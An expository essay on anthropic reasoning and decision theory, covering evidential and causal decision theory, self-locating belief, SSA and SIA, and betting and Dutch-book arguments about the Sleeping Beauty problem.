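# Anthropic reasoning and decision theory: why theories that rate single actions go wrong when the number or place of observers matters

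## What decision theory assumes about the agent, and what anthropic problems change

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know for certain what its choices will lead to. Its central rule is to weigh the value of each possible result by its probability and take the option with the highest average. Anthropic reasoning, a younger subject, concerns what observers may infer from their own existence and from their position among all observers. The physicist Brandon Carter coined the phrase "anthropic principle" in 1974 for the point that observers can find themselves only where observers are possible. The name is slightly misleading, since the idea applies to any observer, human or not.

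Anthropic reasoning and decision theory meet in problems where the number or place of the choosers is uncertain. A person may wake twice and remember only one waking, a machine may copy her, or her birth may depend on a coin toss. The basic formula of standard decision theory leaves such people out.

### Savage's model

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard model in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A *state* is a full description of whatever bears on the decision and lies outside the agent's control. An *outcome* is something the agent cares about. An *act* is a function from states to outcomes: for every way the world might be, it fixes what the agent ends up with. The agent has one probability function P over the states and one utility function u over the outcomes, and the expected utility of an act f is

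EU(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

Thoma illustrates the scheme with someone who is wondering whether to live on a boat or stay in her home town. The boat may or may not be seaworthy. Suppose that life afloat without storm damage has utility 10, life afloat with storm damage 0 and life as usual 5, and that the boat is seaworthy with probability 0.7. Then:

EU(boat) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

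EU(home town) = 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5

Savage derived the probabilities from preferences by proving that anyone whose preferences among acts obey certain axioms ranks those acts as if by this formula, with a unique P. His proof requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, including ones she thinks impossible. It also leaves her own choice out of the states, so P assigns no probability to "I shall live on the boat."

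The table also leads to bad choices if the states depend on the acts. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. Suppose passing is worth 10 and studying subtracts 1. With a single probability p of passing, the expected value is 10p − 1 if he studies and 10p if he does not, so not studying is better whatever p is. The mistake is using the same p for both acts. If he passes with probability 0.8 when he studies and 0.3 when he does not, the expected value is 7 for studying and 3 for not studying.

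### Evidence and causation

Richard Jeffrey's remedy, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), was to treat acts as propositions like any others and use ordinary conditional probabilities. This is evidential decision theory (EDT):

V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) · u(A & Sᵢ)

The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* presents this as an improvement on Savage's theory because it covers cases where acts and states are probabilistically dependent. But conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first toss does not affect the second.

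Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only influence. In David Lewis's version of 1981 the agent considers hypotheses Kᵢ, each a full account of how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does now:

U(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) · u(A & Kᵢ)

The probabilities here are not conditional on the act. Robert Stalnaker had earlier proposed a different formula, which uses the probability of the conditional "if I did A, then Sᵢ would obtain", and Brian Skyrms had proposed a third, which separates the factors an agent can influence from those she cannot. Weirich notes that the versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold.

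EDT and CDT come apart when an act is good news without doing any good. Take two isolated prisoners who think alike. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect; a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If one prisoner believes that her twin will match her choice with probability 0.9, then

V(cooperate) = 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

V(defect) = 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3

and a follower of EDT cooperates. A follower of CDT gives the twin some fixed probability q of cooperating, since her own choice cannot reach the other cell. Cooperation is then worth 3q and defection 3q + 2, so she defects whatever q is. Allan Gibbard and William Harper described the contrast as one between the news value of an act and its efficacy.

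As stated here, both formulas rate an act that one agent performs at one moment. In both, the twin's choice is a fact about the world that the prisoner estimates. She doesn't have to ask which twin she is in the example.

### The agent behind a wall

The researcher Cole Wyeth sorts theories of rationality into three levels by how much they simplify. A theory of actions specifies the best action for a decision maker to take, leaving out her inner workings and treating her as separate from the rest of the universe. A theory of policies specifies the best rule of behaviour, assuming that facts about the rule may affect the world other than through the agent's decisions, as when someone predicts what the agent will do. A theory of agents specifies the best agent to build, given that the agent is a physical part of the universe and runs on physical parts.

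CDT rates single actions. EDT can rate either actions or policies, because it can be extended to a series of choices in more than one way. The agent can condition on her next action or on her whole policy.

Wyeth says the assumed wall between agent and environment makes anthropic effects harder to discuss. It also hides more ordinary facts, such as the risk that an agent will make poor decisions later because it is short of sleep. Wyeth still defends theories of actions as a good approximation most of the time, and considers AIXI, a universal agent with no place in its own world-model, arguably the general solution for such theories. Wyeth knows of no general solution for theories of policies or theories of agents.

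Wyeth moves from rating actions to rating policies because someone may read the policy. In anthropic problems, the same policy may also run in several places at once, which is a reason to rate policies even when nobody reads them. Four assumptions behind the separation between agent and environment matter for what follows.

1. Whoever knows the state knows everything relevant. Savage's formula attaches a single outcome to each pair of act and state, so it makes no further difference who or when the agent is.

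2. One choice takes effect in one place. If a second person makes the same decision elsewhere for the same reasons, the formula has no separate term for her.

3. The number of choosers stays fixed. Neither chance nor the act itself adds or removes anyone who faces the decision.

4. The chooser is sure to exist. The sum runs over all the states, and in each of them there is somebody to do the choosing.

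These assumptions are so obviously true in the boat and exam examples that nobody states them. The Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone has to bet on a coin toss when she may wake twice and not remember the first time, already casts doubt on more than one of them. Even if she is told how the coin landed, she may not know what day it is, and if she wakes twice, she will presumably give the same answer both times.

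### Adding the agent's position to the state

The obvious repair is to describe each state in more detail, for example by replacing "the coin landed tails" with "the coin landed tails and today is Tuesday".

That means giving probabilities to self-locating beliefs. *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry* (Bradley, 2007) defines these as beliefs about who, when or where one is, as opposed to what the world is like. The classic example comes from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he changed what he was doing only when he came to believe that *he* was making it.

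Lewis gives a purer example with two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and they can't find out by learning more about their world because they already know every fact about it.

Lewis handles such cases with centred worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) suggests thinking of a centred world as a triple of a world, a time and an individual, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. In the case of the gods, there is one world with two centres, and a god who has no idea which he is might give each centre probability 1/2. Milano's *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* (2018) gives a more everyday example. Ann's watch has fogged up in the shower. She may know exactly which times it will show and in what order, and still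 not know what it shows now. If she knows only that the time is between seven and eight, she might spread her probability evenly over sixty centres, one for each minute.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that such beliefs form a special category, arguing that differences in ability can explain the differences in action. If my trousers are on fire, my friend and I both believe it and both want me to roll on the ground, but only I can directly make that happen. Ability may well explain why I roll, but it is less help to someone deciding how much to bet that today is Tuesday, which is the kind of question that matters here.

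Lewis said that "very little" happens to decision theory when centred worlds replace worlds. On his view, we assign probabilities and utilities to the centred worlds and carry on as before. Milano confirms that probabilities over sets of centred worlds need no new mathematics, but finds a problem with updating. The standard Bayesian rule, conditionalisation, sets an agent's new probability for a hypothesis equal to her old probability for it given the evidence, so a belief that has reached certainty stays certain. But Bradley points out that a person can be sure that it is January and soon, quite reasonably, be sure that it is February.

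Philosophers have proposed many amendments to conditionalisation. Milano extends it to centred propositions and holds that the result keeps everything essential in Bayesian reasoning. Bradley also wants to depart from Bayesian reasoning as little as possible, but gives up ordinary conditionalisation when an agent divides into several successors and one of them then learns something. Before the division, the agent could not even express the evidence "I am this one". This exception is awkward because copying is common in anthropic problems.

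### Which probabilities?

Even with the updating rule settled, the agent would still need numbers to put on the centres, and here there are rival principles.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2002, is to reason as if one were a random member of the observers who exist in one's *reference class*, the set of observers among whom one counts oneself. Suppose eight people are in a sealed vault, six in green rooms and two in grey, and none can see the colour of her own room. If the reference class is the people in the vault, each should give probability 6/8 to being in a green room, even if no real lottery assigned the rooms. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) suggests a minimal reading of the sampling metaphor, in which a person who has not yet considered the contents of her memories knows only that they must be among those the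 universe produces.

Deciding what to believe is harder when the number of people is unknown. Suppose the vault holds either two people or eight, each with probability 1/2, and someone finds herself inside. If her reference class is the people in the vault, both probabilities stay at 1/2 under SSA, because a random member of that class is certain to be in the vault under either hypothesis.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she should multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers in her situation it contains. The weights are then 1/2 × 2 and 1/2 × 8, so the small vault's probability drops to 0.2.

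SSA has its own difficulty, because its answer depends on the reference class. Suppose ninety other people live outside the vault on either hypothesis, and she includes them in the class. A random member of the class is in the vault with probability 2/92 if the vault is small and 8/98 if it is large. Bayes' theorem then gives the small vault a probability of about 0.21, close to the figure from SIA, although nothing about the vault has changed. Under SIA the wider class makes no difference, because the extra weight on the more populous hypothesis cancels the lower chance of being one of the people inside: 92 × 2/92 is still 2, and 98 × 8/98 is still 8. This is an advantage, but SIA also gives more weight to hypotheses with more people, which many find hard to accept.

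Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes an alternative to both. People should condition on everything they know, including their memories, but state it without using "I" or "now". The evidence becomes "someone with exactly these memories exists". A larger population makes that more likely, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* criticises the method for inflating the estimated population of the universe. The same paper discusses another principle, FIC, which removes the inflation by restoring a sampling step, but the paper leaves a formal theory of reference classes to later work. As of 2026, a person who enlarges her states to include centres therefore still has to choose one of these principles before she can calculate anything.

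### When the act changes the centres

Whichever principle she picks, a difficulty remains, because Savage treats states of the world as outside the agent's control, but her actions may affect who exists.

A woman is alone in a room with a button. If she presses it, a machine makes one copy of her in an identical room, with all her memories up to the moment before the press and a disconnected button. She knows all this and, before choosing, wonders whether she is the original. If she would never press, there is only one centre, and she is certainly the original. If she is sure to press, there are two centres that she cannot tell apart, and both SSA and SIA give her probability 1/2 of being the copy. She needs this probability to decide whether to press, but she cannot work it out until she knows what she will do.

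Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, define a theory of self-locating beliefs as a function of both a decision problem and a policy. It returns probabilities for the points at which the agent might be. To rate an action by CDT, the agent supposes that she takes it at her present point, whichever that is, and follows her policy everywhere else. She can then require only that a policy be *ratifiable*, meaning that someone who expects to follow it sees no gain in departing from it. A problem may have several ratifiable policies or none.

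### Policies and ex ante value

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every observation the agent might make. If she observes the same thing every time she chooses, her policy is a single set of probabilities over actions. Cooper and colleagues study this case.

The *ex ante* value of a policy is its expected utility as judged before the agent has learned anything within the problem. Call a complete course of events, from the initial state to the end, a history h. Then the value of a policy π is

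E[u | π] = Σ P(h | π) · u(h), summed over all histories h.

The formula contains no probability of being this person or that one. If two people carry out the policy, the history includes both of their actions. Histories in which nobody is there to choose still count, with whatever utility they have.

A small example shows how much can change. Two exact copies sit in identical rooms, and each must press left or right. They share the winnings: 8 if they press different buttons, 2 if both press left, nothing if both press right. Someone rating single actions sees that she should press right if her copy presses left, and left if her copy presses right. But her copy is reasoning in the same way, and if they both settle on one button they get 2 at best. If each presses left with probability p, independently of the other, the ex ante value is

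2p² + 8 × 2p(1 − p) = 16p − 14p²

which is highest at p = 4/7, where it is about 4.57. Given that policy, the two single actions are exactly as good as each other: pressing left is worth 4/7 × 2 + 3/7 × 8, pressing right 4/7 × 8, and both come to 32/7. So the theory of actions has no objection to the best policy, but it gives her no reason to mix the buttons in that proportion, or at all.

Savage's model can handle this case if "act" means something like "press left with probability 4/7 in whichever room I am in". But the model then rates a policy, not the single press now open to her.

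The ex ante standard also has a weakness. Cooper and colleagues describe this standard as what the agent would have wanted to commit herself to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. A person who goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday could have made such a commitment on Sunday, but someone just created as the result of a coin toss did not exist earlier. She may fairly ask why she should follow a plan she was never in a position to make.

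## Sleeping Beauty: bets offered to someone who may be woken twice

On Sunday some researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the Monday waking. Beauty knows these rules before she falls asleep, but when she wakes she cannot tell what day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads?

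The philosopher Arnold Zuboff worked on similar puzzles in unpublished writing of the 1980s. His versions ran over many days, and the sleeper was woken every day if the coin landed one way and only once if it landed the other. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein included a short version as an example in a 1997 paper on decisions with imperfect recall, gave reasons for two answers and left the question open. Robert Stalnaker, who knew of Zuboff's examples, named the problem. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000), a five-page paper that argues for 1/3, made it famous. People who agree with that answer are called thirders, and those who answer 1/2 are called halfers. Thirders have written most of the published defences.

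### Elga's argument for 1/3

When Beauty wakes, she knows she is in one of three situations: heads and Monday (H1), tails and Monday (T1), or tails and Tuesday (T2). T1 and T2 are two centres in the same world. Elga compares these situations two at a time.

Suppose first that someone tells her the coin landed tails. She is then in T1 or T2. These feel exactly alike to her, and the same facts about the world hold in both. She has no reason to favour either, so P(T1) = P(T2).

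Now suppose that someone tells her instead that it is Monday, which leaves H1 and T1. The researchers need the coin only to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday, so they could toss it on Monday night, and Elga holds that the timing should not affect her answer. If they do toss it then, the fair coin has not been tossed when she is asked, and she should give heads a probability of 1/2. So P(H1) = P(T1).

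All three probabilities are therefore equal, so the probability of heads is 1/3. Counting wakings gives the same number, because if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

Elga admits that this conclusion is odd. On Sunday Beauty gives heads 1/2, and she is certain that on Monday she will give it 1/3, even though she will learn nothing in between that rules out a possible world and will get the drug only after the first waking. This conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, under which someone who foresees such a change, and expects neither new information nor a mental lapse, should make it at once. Elga attributes the change to the date having become relevant. On waking, she gives heads 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and her overall figure is a weighted average of the two: 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. Others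 think the conflict is only apparent. Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that a standard Bayesian model can represent the problem, and that the thirder's answer then satisfies the usual principles.

### Lewis's argument for 1/2

David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty should still give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes. She gave it 1/2 on Sunday, and she learns nothing about the coin by waking, because she was sure to wake at least once however it landed. Lewis accepted that T1 and T2 are equally probable, which gives them 1/4 each.

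He also agreed with Elga that Beauty should conditionalise if she then learns that it is Monday. Her probability for heads becomes

P(H1) / (P(H1) + P(T1)) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Elga then assumes that heads has probability 1/2 once Beauty knows it is Monday, and derives that it has probability 1/3 when she wakes. Lewis instead assumes that heads has probability 1/2 when she wakes, and derives 2/3 once she knows it is Monday. Nobody who accepts the shared steps can assign 1/2 at both points, because ruling out T2 removes some of the probability of tails and none of the probability of heads.

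Lewis's position looks worst when the coin is tossed after the Monday waking. Beauty knows that it is Monday and that the coin is fair and has not been tossed, yet she thinks it will probably land heads. Some halfers avoid this by giving up a shared step. Briggs's *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (2009) sets out a Halfer Rule on which Beauty uses her evidence only to rule out whole worlds, conditionalises on that, and then divides each world's probability among the centres it contains. "It is Monday" rules out neither the heads world nor the tails world, so heads has probability 1/2 both before and after she learns it. Halfers who hold this view are called double halfers. The matching Thirder Rule is the self-indication assumption applied to wakings, with each world weighted by the number of centres in it.

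Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends Lewis's numbers by challenging the late toss. Zhang takes up Marc Burock's objection that a Beauty who knows the coin will be tossed on Monday night learns that it has not been tossed yet when she hears that it is Monday. In the original problem, she always believes that the toss is over. If the researchers toss the coin on Sunday and use it only to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday, Zhang argues, she should give H1 a probability of 1/2 and T1 a probability of 1/4, then raise H1 to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday.

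The point about information is fair, but the calculation starts from 1/2 and 1/4, which are the numbers in dispute. A thirder would start from 1/3 and 1/3 and get 1/2. Zhang must also hold that the time of the toss matters to someone who has seen no result either way, which is hard to believe of an ordinary coin. Zhang answers the counting argument by saying that the frequency of wakings measures an event's weight, not its probability. If a game pays 1 on heads and 2 on tails, a third of the winnings come from heads in the long run, but nobody concludes that heads has probability 1/3. A thirder can reply that Beauty wants to know which waking this is, while the player of that game is not trying to work out which of her winnings she is holding.

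### The price of a ticket

Argument has not settled the matter, so several philosophers have turned to bets, hoping to find that one of the two answers would cost Beauty money.

Suppose that at every waking someone offers her a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, at a price of c pounds. She knows about this arrangement from the start, she settles up on Wednesday, and she wants as much money in total as she can get on average. On Sunday it is easy to see what she should plan to do. If she buys at every waking, she loses c on heads, and on tails she buys two tickets and gains 2(1 − c). The ex ante value of the policy is

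1/2 × (−c) + 1/2 × 2(1 − c) = 1 − 3c/2,

which is positive as long as c is below 2/3. If she buys with some probability p each time, this value is merely multiplied by p, so mixing doesn't help.

When she wakes, what she pays depends on her credence and on her decision theory.

A thirder who follows causal decision theory gives tails a probability of 2/3. Buying now has no influence on what she does at the other waking, if there is one, so any gain or loss then is the same whether or not she buys now, and she can leave it out of the calculation. Buying is worth 2/3 × (1 − c) − 1/3 × c = 2/3 − c. She therefore pays up to 2/3, which matches the best policy.

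A halfer who follows evidential decision theory gives tails a probability of 1/2, but she treats her present choice as evidence about her choice at the other waking. She has the same information and reasons the same way at both wakings, so if she buys now, she can be practically certain that she buys twice if the coin lands tails. Buying is therefore worth 1/2 × (−c) + 1/2 × 2(1 − c), the same expression as for the ex ante policy, so she too pays up to 2/3.

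If the credences and the decision theories change partners, the prices are wrong. A halfer who follows CDT values the ticket at 1/2 − c, since she counts neither the extra waking nor the extra purchase. A thirder who follows EDT counts both:

1/3 × (−c) + 2/3 × 2(1 − c) = 4/3 − 5c/3,

so she pays up to 4/5.

| Highest acceptable price | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |

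If the ticket costs 60p, the halfer with CDT turns it down and misses an average gain of 10p per experiment. If it costs 75p, the thirder with EDT buys it every time and loses 12.5p per experiment on average.

The gap widens when tails leads to more wakings, as in Zuboff's versions. With N wakings on tails and one on heads, the best policy, the causal thirder and the evidential halfer all have a limit of N/(N + 1). The causal halfer stays at 1/2. The evidential thirder has a limit of N²/(N² + 1), because N enters her sum twice, through her credence and through the number of tickets. With nine wakings, the best policy is to pay at most 90p, but she will pay over 98p.

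This makes the ticket a poor test of belief. A bettor who gives tails probability q will pay up to q if she follows CDT and up to 2q/(1 + q) if she follows EDT. Someone who watches Beauty pay 66p and refuse at 67p can't tell whether she is a causal thirder or an evidential halfer. A limit of 1/2 fits both a causal halfer and an evidential bettor who gives tails a probability of 1/3, an answer that nobody defends but that the bets alone do not exclude. Anyone who uses Beauty's bets to argue that the probability of heads is 1/3 must therefore assume CDT, since the same bets support 1/2 under EDT.

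### Sure losses for the mismatched pairs

Pricing a ticket somewhat too low or too high is a minor fault. It is worse to accept several bets that each look good at the time but together lose money however the coin lands. Christopher Hitchcock constructed such a Dutch book against halfers in 2004.

On Sunday the bookmaker offers Beauty an even-odds bet of 15 on tails. Each time she wakes, he offers her an even-odds bet of 10 on heads. A halfer who follows CDT considers all of these bets fair, and would be keen to accept them with a few pence extra on each. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 on the Sunday bet and wins 10 on Monday, for a net loss of 5. If it lands tails, she wins 15 and then loses 10 twice, which is also a net loss of 5.

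Briggs, drawing on Frank Arntzenius, notes that this works only because she follows CDT. A halfer who follows EDT expects to lose 20, not 10, if the coin landed tails, so she values the waking bet at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 and declines it. A thirder who follows CDT also declines, because she values the bet at 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10, or about −3.33.

Briggs then constructs a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. On Sunday Beauty can take an even-odds bet of 15 on heads. At each waking she can take a bet that loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails, with small sweeteners. The arithmetic is easier to check if the 5 is replaced with 7. An evidential thirder expects to win the 7 twice, so she values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 14 = 8/3 and accepts. With both bets, she loses 5 if the coin lands heads (15 − 20) and 1 if it lands tails (−15 + 14). The other three kinds of bettor refuse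 the waking bet, which is worth −2 to a causal thirder, −3 to an evidential halfer and −6.5 to a causal halfer.

A sure loss counts as a Dutch book only if Beauty knows how the betting works, because anyone will lose to a bookmaker who can look at the coin before deciding which bet to offer. This condition defeats an earlier argument by Joseph Halpern, which seemed to expose thirders to a sure loss whatever their decision theory. In his example, Beauty bets 15 on heads at even odds on Sunday, and on Monday she takes a bet that loses 20 on heads and wins 10 on tails. If the second bet is offered only on Monday, she loses 5 either way. But if she knows it is offered only then, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, so her probability for heads goes back to 1/2 and she refuses. If the bet is offered on Tuesday as well, she wins 10 twice on tails and finishes 5 ahead. Hitchcock's bookmaker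 avoids the problem by going to sleep when Beauty does, taking the same drug and waking on the same schedule, so he never knows more than she does.

Briggs also proves a result in the opposite direction, namely that causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from Dutch books. Both accept a bet exactly when

Σ P(W) · N(W) · X(W) > 0, summed over all worlds W,

where P(W) is the probability of the world before anyone counts wakings, N(W) is the number of wakings in it and X(W) is what the bet pays there each time. For the thirder the factor N(W) comes from her credence, and for the halfer it comes from the number of bets she expects to make. Either of them bets like an imaginary person who places a single bet in each world at N(W) times the stake, and an older theorem of Paul Teller's protects that person as long as she updates by conditionalisation.

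Writers disagree about how much a Dutch book proves. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that falling for one does not make a halfer irrational. The essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that someone who is already awake and has made no commitment need not be swayed by a loss that was foreseeable on Sunday.

### A book against evidential halfers

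Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking, so it does not show that halfers can always keep their answer by adopting EDT. Mike Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty breaks this assumption by adding a second coin toss, which decides whether Beauty sees red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday or the other way round. Suppose she sees red. Under the Halfer Rule, she rules out the world in which heads came up and Monday's paper was blue. Three equally probable worlds remain, and only one is a heads world, so her probability for heads drops to 1/3. Blue paper would have the same effect, even though the paper's colour has nothing to do with the original coin. Briggs counts this instability against halfing. John Pittard has suggested that halfers need a different rule, which could treat the present waking as a random draw from the wakings in the actual world and so keep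 heads at 1/2 here.

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) removes the dispute about credences. In its version of the problem, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the other of those two colours. This gives four equally probable sequences of colours.

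On Sunday the bookmaker offers Beauty a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin came up grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if the second coin came up "opposite". He makes no offer in a grey room.

| | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
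| Tuesday | no bet | +9 | +9 | no bet |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Everyone should want the Sunday ticket, which costs 20 and is worth 21 on average. If Beauty then wakes in a white room, she can rule out the sequence black then grey. The three remaining sequences each contain exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders agree that each has probability 1/3, and that "opposite" has probability 2/3. Under CDT, the ticket offered on waking is worth 2/3 × 33 = 22, less than its price of 24, so she turns it down.

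Under EDT she reasons that if she buys in a white room, she would surely buy in a black one too, because the two colours play symmetrical parts in the set-up. On "opposite" she gains 9 twice and on grey she loses 24 once, so the purchase is worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, and she buys. She would do the same in a black room, so she is sure to lose 2 overall. Judged on Sunday, always buying the second ticket has an average value of −3.

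She goes wrong because she considers only the sequences that she still thinks possible. Her policy for black rooms costs her 24 when black is followed by grey, but a white room rules that sequence out, so she counts the profits she would make in black rooms and leaves out the losses. Conitzer describes how a causal thirder might explain this. On this view, an evidential halfer makes two errors in the original problem. She counts the effects of her act several times over, and she fails to give extra weight to worlds with several wakings like this one. The errors cancel when the wakings at which she acts alike are the same as the wakings she can't tell apart. Here, white and black rooms present her with the same choice, but she can tell them apart, so only the double counting remains. Conitzer's own conclusion is more limited. Since the credences in this version hardly seem open to dispute,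 the problem appears to lie with EDT and not with halfing, at least for this set of bets.

She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. That might be reasonable if a doctor had found that she uses different parts of her brain in rooms of different colours. But the objection to EDT needs only one case in which the Dutch book works, such as one where the doctor has found that colour has no influence on her decisions. The book still works if she is 99 per cent sure that she will choose the same way in both rooms. The objection does not depend entirely on amnesia, because Conitzer also gives a version for two people with similar minds and a joint account.

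*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) gives a simpler example of the same fault, without a bookmaker. A three-sided coin lands on heads, tails or its edge, each with probability 1/3. Beauty wakes once in room 1 on heads, once in room 2 on tails, and once in each room on the edge. Each time she wakes, she chooses left or right. Left pays 3 on heads or tails, and right pays 2 on the edge. Always choosing left has an expected payoff of 2, against 4/3 for always choosing right. In room 1 she can exclude tails, so heads and the edge have probability 1/2 each. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she values left at 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. She values right at 1/2 × 4 = 2, because she expects that if she chooses right in room 1, she will also choose it in room 2, for a total of 4 on the edge. She therefore chooses right in room 1, and the same reasoning leads her to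 choose right in room 2.

Halfers therefore can't rely on EDT to avoid every Dutch book. A thirder who follows CDT avoids all the Dutch books described here, but this supports her position only if CDT is otherwise acceptable.

### A bettor who cares about growth

In all the calculations so far, the goal is to maximise average winnings. Abramowitz (2025) argues in *Sleeping Kelly* that this is a bad goal for someone who bets repeatedly from a single stock of money. For example, a bet on a fair coin that multiplies her wealth by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails has an average multiplier of 1.05. But one heads and one tails together multiply her wealth by 0.9, so if she keeps betting everything she has, she will almost certainly be ruined. The usual alternative is the Kelly criterion, which is to maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth, or equivalently the average of its logarithm.

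Abramowitz lets Beauty stake a fraction a of her wealth on tails on Sunday and a fraction b at each waking, always at even odds. She doesn't know how much money she has at any waking, so b has to be a fraction. If she wanted the highest average wealth she would set both fractions to 1. Half the time this multiplies her money by eight, and the other half it leaves her with nothing. For growth, she looks at what happens over one heads and one tails together, which multiply her wealth by

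(1 − a)(1 − b) × (1 + a)(1 + b)².

The maximum is at a = 0 and b = 1/3, so she bets nothing on the fair coin on Sunday and stakes a third of her wealth on tails each time she wakes. Over two experiments, one landing heads and one tails, her wealth grows by a factor of 32/27, an average of roughly 9 per cent per experiment.

A thirder who thinks about a single waking reaches the same stake. With probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, she maximises

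1/3 × log(1 − b) + 2/3 × log(1 + b),

while the ex ante calculation maximises

1/2 × log(1 − b) + 1/2 × 2 log(1 + b).

The second expression is one and a half times the first, so both peak at b = 1/3, and the plan she makes on Sunday still looks best to her when she wakes.

Abramowitz also shows that a thirder who accepts only bets that increase her growth rate is safe from Dutch books. Multiplying her conditions for accepting the Sunday bet and the waking bet shows that her wealth must rise over one heads and one tails, so she can't lose money on both results. A halfer can. Suppose the Sunday bet multiplies her wealth by 0.6 on heads and 2 on tails, and the waking bet multiplies it by 1.5 on heads and 0.7 on tails. With probabilities of 1/2 she accepts both, because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 are above 1. She is then left with 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 of her wealth on heads and, because she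 takes the waking bet twice, 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98 on tails.

This halfer reasons causally, though, because she considers each bet in isolation. If she instead treats her stake as evidence about her stake at the other waking, she maximises the ex ante expression and also stakes a third. An evidential thirder would stake three fifths, and a causal halfer would stake nothing. The stakes therefore follow the same pattern as the ticket prices, despite the change of goal, and we can infer no more about belief from them than from the prices. Abramowitz is right that a growth bettor should refuse Hitchcock's bets of 15 and 10 if they are large relative to her wealth. But if she has 10,000 in the bank, adding a few pence to each bet will make a causal halfer accept, and Hitchcock's Dutch book works again.

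### When the trouble is coordination

In 2013, James Shaw used a decision problem to argue against thirders. In his Waking Game, Beauty wakes once on heads and four times on tails, and presses left or right each time. On heads, left pays $400 and right pays $200. On tails, she gets $100 if she always pressed left and $200 if she always pressed right. If she mixed, what she did on Monday determines which of these two amounts she gets. Always pressing left is worth $250 on average, and always pressing right is worth $200. A thirder who follows CDT gives heads a probability of only 1/5 and presses right, while a halfer presses left.

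Conitzer answers with a game without a coin toss. Beauty wakes on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, forgetting each waking before the next, and presses left or right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses right, $300 if she presses right once, nothing if she presses right twice, and $100 if she presses right all three times.

Suppose she is convinced, like Shaw's Beauty, that she presses the same button on both of the other days. Pressing right today then raises her total from $200 to $300 if she presses left on the other days, and from nothing to $100 if she presses right on them. Under CDT she should press right in either case, and because she reasons the same way every day, she ends up with $100 instead of the $200 she would have had by always pressing left. Her credences aren't to blame, because halfers and thirders agree that each day has probability 1/3.

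Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. On heads the rules stay as they were, and on tails Beauty receives $100 for each press on the left. She wakes three times either way, so she should give heads 0.99, and she still presses right, which earns her $99 on average. If she mixed up the numbers and gave tails 0.99, she would press left and earn $201. She would earn more with the false belief, but nobody would call it correct. Her earnings therefore don't show whether her credences are right, and the same doubt applies to Shaw's argument against thirders.

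The value of each press depends on the others, and she can't coordinate them. Shaw did not let her randomise. If she may do so afresh at each waking, her best policy is to press right with a probability of about 0.15, which is worth about $221. If she expects to follow that policy, she finds left and right equally good at each waking, as the two copies did with their buttons, so CDT permits it. But CDT also permits always pressing right, which is worth less than half as much.

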